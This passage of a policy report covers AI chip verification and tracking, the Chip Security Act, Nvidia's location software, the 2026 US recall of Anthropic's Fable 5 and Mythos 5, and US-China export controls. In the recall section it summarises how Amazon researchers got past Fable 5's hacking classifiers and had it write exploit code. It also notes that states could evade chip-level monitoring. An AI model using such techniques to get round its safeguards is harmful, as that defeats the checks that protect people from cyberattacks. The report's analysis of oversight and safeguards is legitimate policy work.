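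The formula holds only if inspectors can recognize a genuine chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works rather than rely on its labels. They rate video inspection lower than a visit because footage is easier to fake.

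Officials could also require owners to send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. Under a random return scheme, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. An owner who had let the chip leave the country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centers already replace failed chips (about 0.45 percent a year in one fleet of 1,056), and BIS could lend a substitute while it examined the original. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

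All these checks work better with a list of which chips should be at each site, but BIS has only a partial one. Its license applications and export filings record what companies shipped, not what a site holds now. Only a group of approved foreign data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. It would cover chips resold abroad only if resellers and foreign governments cooperated, and they are least likely to cooperate in the places where officials most need the information.

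### Checking customers and their declared use

Officials who know where a chip is may still not know who is using it, because a customer in another country can rent it over the internet. The US rule of November 2026 requires customer checks for this reason (see "Conditions on chip sales to third countries, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026").

Exporters already collect basic facts about a buyer, such as its address, date of incorporation and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also trace the buyer's ultimate owners and screen its owners and directors against the Entity List and sanctions lists. Commercial services can automate much of this, though they miss owners who don't appear in their data. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they can't detect later changes in the buyer's behavior.

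To check use, an auditor can compare a customer's declared purpose with its known business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips deserves a second look. For customers who rent, the cloud provider can calculate how much computing each one did:

compute = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. The chips perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law over the same period would take about 32,000 such chips. A regulator with these records could test a developer's claim that it had stayed below the threshold, at least for rented chips. But each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that providers share information,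 as banks do to detect fraud.

### Six layers of evidence about computation

Billing records measure how much a customer computed but not what it computed. To check a rule about training or testing, a verifier has to know which model, data and code the chips were running. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how rival states could establish this without revealing their secrets. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A verifier has to confirm that a state has described its declared work accurately and that no other large-scale work is going on. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough to confirm both.

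Security features inside the chips form the first layer of verification. Some are already common, including secure boot, which lets a machine start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. A chip with suitable features could log traces of its activity for later analysis. This would give the clearest view of how the chip is used, but each state would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and China would have good reason to doubt logs from an American chip. Either side might also have to replace older chips that are not secure enough.

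Network taps address that distrust. They are separate devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Someone other than the chipmaker builds the tap, so it still provides evidence if the features inside a chip prove unreliable. Engineers could attach some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

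The next layer uses analog sensors such as power meters. They don't read the chips' data, so they remain useful if the verifier can't interpret the traffic or stops trusting the taps. A power reading helps a verifier estimate how much work a data center has done and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. It reveals much less about the kind of work, so Baker and colleagues also propose rerunning parts of the declared work on secure chips.

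Whistleblowers can report things that no device has recorded, such as a project at an undeclared site. Whistleblower programs are simple and have precedents. The US Senate has passed a bill against chip smuggling that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Inspectors can interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies, which helps when staff are too frightened or too loyal to come forward. National intelligence agencies, the final layer, can act even when the other state refuses all cooperation. But other governments may be unable to check what an agency reports, so its findings are a weak basis for joint action.

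The claim that each layer could suffice applies to complete versions, and complete versions of the technical layers do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For now, a verifier would depend mainly on people. The human layers could fail together, because a state that can run a secret project with a small, loyal team may defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

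### Re-running samples of a training run

A verifier can check a declared training run without repeating all of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records the data and code it used between snapshots. It also gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The verifier later picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeats the recorded steps from the snapshot at the start of each interval, and compares the result with the snapshot at the end. The result and the saved snapshot may differ slightly because chips don't always round numbers the same way, so the parties must agree beforehand how much difference to accept.

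The sampling formula for inspections applies here too. If the developer has misreported 5 percent of the intervals, re-running 60 intervals chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misreported interval. In an imaginary run of 10²⁶ operations divided into 10,000 intervals, those 60 are 0.6 percent of the work, and re-running them would occupy fewer than 200 of the chips in the earlier example for 90 days. Shorter intervals would reduce the computation needed for the check, but the developer would have to store more snapshots.

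The verifier then compares the confirmed work with what the data center could have done. Suppose the verifier can confirm how a site with 10,000 of these chips used 95 percent of its chip time over 90 days. The other 5 percent could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the American and European thresholds. At a group of sites with 100,000 chips, the same 5 percent over a year could supply 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU's threshold. Verifying a whole country may therefore require a stricter standard of proof than verifying one data center.

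Re-running requires the model's weights, data and code, which a developer will not send to a rival government. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data center that all parties consider secure enough to prevent leaks. Confidential Computing could add protection by letting only jointly approved code run and hiding each side's data from the other. The verifier would learn only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order" and doubt that existing chips can keep out a determined state.

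The same technique could help outside testers, because a secure system could confirm that the weights under test match those the company has released.

### What is ready and what needs research

Scher and Thiergart think that most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research, but that states could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because access can substitute for technology. If a state admits inspectors, lets them interview staff and shows them its code, verification requires fewer sophisticated devices. Without that access, verification will have to wait until the devices are developed.

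Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs could start now. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a kind of secure add-on processor called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip connects to. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed designing taps, or finding existing devices that would serve, as an open task. They also called for tamper-proof enclosures, small clusters that both sides could secure, and independent teams to attack the designs before governments relied on them.

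Verifiers could also make a group of chips bad at training instead of monitoring what the group does. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data after each step, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart propose fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips and very slow links to the outside. They think this needs physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and that the verifier never has to see the code.

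In an example with invented numbers, a group of chips has to exchange 200 gigabytes after every training step, and each step takes 10 seconds to compute. Over a link that carries one gigabit per second, the exchange takes 1,600 seconds, so training runs about 160 times slower. The same link could easily carry text for thousands of users. The slowdown would shrink if researchers found ways to train with less communication.

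### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

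Representative Bill Huizenga offered a more flexible version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the commerce secretary report on the options within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. Exported data-center chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country under a US arms embargo or another country the secretary names. The mechanism could be response-time checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site or regular statements from a trusted company that controls the chips. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

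Huizenga's text would also let the secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. BIS has no such register now. The secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

The Senate's defense bill included the act by November 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include the act in the final bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text had changed little. As of early December, Congress had not released or passed the final bill, though it has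 passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The act would help the US keep chips out of China, but a buyer elsewhere could comply fully while training a dangerous model without any safety tests. It could still help a government enforce a standard, because a government must know who has chips before it can make access to them conditional on good conduct. Under Huizenga's text, the secretary would also consider whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on whole countries.

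### Nvidia's own system

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 without waiting for a law to require it. The software gathers data on the chips in a customer's data center. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, an earlier account of the technology in Tom's Hardware, describes using network delays to estimate location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software's source code is public and customers install it on their own servers. It reads data without controlling the chips and sends that data to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

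In early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring the system only for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status. On November 30, it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the US would have to use it so they could prove their chips' location in US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

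A government that relies on this system must trust the seller. Earlier in 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China. He said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed, which denied wrongdoing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23. Nvidia's count may have been accurate, but outsiders had no independent record to check it against.

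### Security, trust and cost

Nvidia objected in August 2025 to proposals for "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It argued that any hidden means of control would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in the 1990s. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

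The comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check. Having a chip sign a message to prove its identity doesn't let anyone read its data or turn it off, and customers can inspect the code of Nvidia's program. Still, any added software can contain mistakes, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. Because of the danger of abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action carried out through the hardware.

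Foreign buyers may doubt the American assurances. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. But it does not stop the secretary from requiring these under other powers, and it allows for stricter mechanisms later. Buyers who fear a future cutoff may look for chips from another country. Letting them choose an audit by a firm they trust, as the text permits, might reduce that fear.

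An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own system undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the company has not published how often the system gets a location wrong. Even a small error rate could overwhelm investigators. If officials checked a million chips a week and 0.1 percent gave a false alarm, they would have 1,000 cases to investigate. Following up could easily cost more than the servers.

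### What chip monitoring cannot reach

Many advanced chips are already outside any tracking scheme. An update could add location checks to recent chips if their owners installed it. Huizenga's requirement applies to exports and transfers, so it does not appear to cover a chip that a foreign owner already has and keeps in place. These chips will matter less as they wear out and faster ones replace them, but that will take years.

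Advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, also make monitoring harder. A verifier that watches only the largest data centers could miss a project spread across smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might matter, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Doing so would require more inspectors and intrude more on ordinary business.

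Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A regulator could lower its threshold to match, but the rule would then cover many more companies, most of them doing harmless work.

Some dangerous work needs few chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that a weapons project may need so little compute that its sponsors could obtain the chips domestically. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can use the model without a large data center. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights from leaving the data center that holds them and monitoring that site closely.

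## The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Tracking chips does little to control a finished model that anyone can use over the internet. In June 2026 the US government used export law to control access to models directly, ordering Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the US has used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic changed a safeguard and federal researchers tested it. The government was in effect using export law as a domestic safety standard, without having published one.

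### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

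On June 11 Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, told officials that its researchers had "jailbroken" Fable 5, or got around its safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not do so. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

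According to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

After two weeks of talks, a second letter from Lutnick, dated June 26, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organizations named in its annex. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier that month. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

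Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

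### Why one letter took the models offline everywhere

BIS usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also impose a requirement on one company, privately and with immediate effect, by sending an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Those letters concerned specific customers, but the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

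The letter also applied to "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country. For example, a laboratory in California that gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa needs the same license it would need to send them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

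If the order had covered only exports across the border, Anthropic could have tried blocking connections from abroad while still serving customers at home. The deemed-export requirement meant it also had to know the nationality of everyone using the models in the United States. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the letter left no time to develop one. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that internal tools and automated agents could pass a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model without anyone logging in to Anthropic directly.

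Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by Dawn, 2026). The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says no one had previously used these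 grounds for a requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country.

A person using Fable 5 sends and receives text but never receives the model's weights. The administration had already abandoned the earlier control on weights (see "Conditions on chip sales to third countries, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026"). BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

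Rozenshtein finds the government's theory partly plausible. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

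Commerce could also argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, training another model on the first one's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

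Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there was no longer a ban for the court to lift.

### What standard applied

A chip exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance and compare it with a published limit. Anthropic had no such limit to check its models against, and officials and their allies gave explanations for the license requirement that implied different tests.

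One administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. By this account, the test was the model's capability. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, emphasized the jailbreak instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

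The outcome fits Sacks's account better than a pure capability test, since the new classifier did not make the underlying model less capable. It also casts doubt on the letter's stated aim of keeping the models from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and the classifier did not change who could use Fable 5. If the government had only wanted to deny the models to a few rival states, it would have had little reason to cut off allies or to lift the ban in return for a safeguard. It was, at least in part, requiring a developer to make its product safer.

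Officials also had a chance to apply a standard before the release. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Axios's source said only that it had not objected. Either way, Anthropic had gone through government testing but could not rely on the result for even a week.

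### Who checked, and what they published

The first evidence came from Amazon, which declined to discuss it publicly. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

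These were the company's own tests in its own defense. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. That is useful outside support, although Anthropic gave her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

CAISI's test was the main government check on the repair, and the public account of its findings came from Anthropic. The company says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it weakens the case for the original recall, because the old safeguards were the ones that had supposedly failed.

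Anthropic also says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it flags more harmless coding requests as well. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The percentage also doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has found yet.

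### What appeal Anthropic had

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked him what criteria he would use to grant one or lift the requirement. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked who had evaluated the models, whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

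Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, who told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. A company valued at more than $900 billion can get such meetings, but a small developer might not, so it would have more need of a formal appeal.

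### The security case and Anthropic's objection

The government's case depends on how much harm a delay could have caused. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and built on a model with exceptional hacking ability. If the jailbreak unlocked that ability, attackers could have done serious damage while experts argued about it. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, finds this persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and calls stopping access before settling the technical merits the conservative approach. Senior officials also told Politico that they had acted only after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them.

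Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a good objection to recalling models over any successful jailbreak. It is weaker against a rule limited to models with Mythos-level abilities, which would not have affected most of the industry. Under that rule, it matters most whether the jailbreak exposed those abilities, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that it did not.

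Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release. In an essay that month, before the letter arrived, Amodei argued for a power to "block or deter deployment" of frontier models that third-party assessments found to pose unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 30 it promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also called for binding regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

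Anthropic's testing commitments are voluntary, but Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the license requirement, which gives the company a strong reason to honor them. Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale could supply part of the missing standard, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

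Some critics suspected that the license requirement was revenge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures, so it does not establish why Commerce acted. If Commerce had applied a published standard to every developer, the suspicion would have been much easier to test.

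### Reactions abroad

Customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Foreign organizations that used Mythos 5 waited longer because the June 26 approval covered only US organizations. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, but he did not quantify the damage.

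European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation on frontier AI. In France, politicians from several parties demanded AI that no foreign government could turn off. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a report by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, proposed measures for greater European digital autonomy.

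These statements show alarm, but they don't show that Europe will replace American models. European developers are well behind, and The Decoder notes that the region also lacks large data centers and power generation. The order gave allies a reason to increase s, the term in the earlier inequality for the share of supply they can get elsewhere, though they may not be willing to pay for it. Washington had not asked them to adopt any safety rule, so their reaction doesn't show whether a cutoff can get countries to adopt one.

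### Whether the government put similar limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers before they got access. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

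The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar limits is therefore right about access but wrong about the law. OpenAI agreed to a request to delay the wide release of a new model, and no license requirement or threat of penalties is publicly known. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on the market. But OpenAI received its request within weeks of seeing what happened when Anthropic refused one. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had told Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House".

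The White House denied that it had cleared GPT-5.6. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that the June 2 executive order rejects mandatory licensing.

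## US chip controls on China and China's controls on minerals

The US withdrew its license requirement for Anthropic's models once the company had repaired a safeguard, but it has never offered China similar terms for chips. Since October 2022 the US has restricted chip sales to limit what China can do with them, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The two governments began suspending some of these measures in late 2025, and in 2026 they added AI risks to their trade talks.

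### Three rounds of chip controls

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), officials feared that China would use the computing power to modernize its armed forces, design weapons and carry out mass surveillance. They also controlled the equipment because China could otherwise make the chips itself.

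BIS issued two more rules in October 2023. One covered additional chipmaking machines. The other changed the performance limits for chips and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, where buyers might have passed chips on to China.

The December 2024 rule targeted China's own chip production. It covered more chipmaking machines, including some made abroad, and put new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need alongside their processors. BIS also clarified that a software key is controlled like the software it unlocks, so a Chinese chip designer can't keep using a controlled design program just by renewing its key. On the same day, BIS added Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to the Entity List.

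American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved little if Japanese and Dutch companies had filled the orders. In 2023 Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation below extreme ultraviolet. Neither government named China in its rule. The US then exempted both countries' shipments from its December 2024 controls on foreign-made machines. This exemption is the closest the chip rules have come to rewarding a state for adopting a standard, but the standard was an export control and did not affect how anyone develops AI.

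### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule limits case-by-case review of exports to China to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just within these limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's H200 is well within them, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license.

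Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also caps export volume. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau can be at most half the total shipped to American customers for domestic use since the model's launch. If a company had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could export 500,000. Each eligible model has its own allowance, so China's allowance for an older chip stops growing when American customers move on to newer ones.

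Besides the laboratory tests described earlier, the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer for an order because of the sale. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep military users from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of any model trained on them with anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on rented H200s. BIS could easily see that the company had published a model, but it would struggle to prove which chips the company had used to train it.

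Case-by-case review is available only for shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for shipments to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before going to China, which lets the US government collect its 25 percent share as an import tariff.

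By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee, as reported in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 879,868 H200s could complete about 27 training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. However, Beijing kept many of the approved chips out of China.

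### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

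These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales. Both figures still suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

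The most common explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. A company that fills its data center with H200s has less reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei then has less money and fewer users to help it improve its chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this explanation in November and added that China might still be years behind (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*).

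Distrust probably contributed too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Verification features make a chip less attractive to buyers who think those features could also be used for spying. Beijing may also have been waiting for a better offer. Trump suggested in November that the US might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

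The refusal weakens any plan to use chips as a bargaining tool. The Chinese government decides whether to comply, and it also counts the harm that imports do to domestic chipmakers, so V, the value of the supply in the earlier inequality, can't be estimated only from what Chinese companies would pay. In the earlier example, the target complied at p = 0.7 because its expected loss of 14 exceeded the compliance cost of 10. If the government subtracts 15 for the harm to domestic chipmakers, V falls from 40 to 25 and the expected loss falls to 8.75, so it refuses.

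Beijing might value a newer chip more than an H200, so a threat to withhold Blackwell chips could carry more weight. But the US has so far treated its best chips as the ones it most needs to keep from China.

### China's mineral controls

China responded to the December 2024 chip rule within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightening its review of graphite exports. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. Much like US export law, the ban also applied to companies in other countries, prohibiting them from passing Chinese supplies on to American buyers.

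In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earth elements, which go into the magnets in motors, missiles and hard drives. China was responding to the tariffs rather than to chip controls, but the licensing requirement cut supplies to American factories and showed Beijing how much pressure it could apply.

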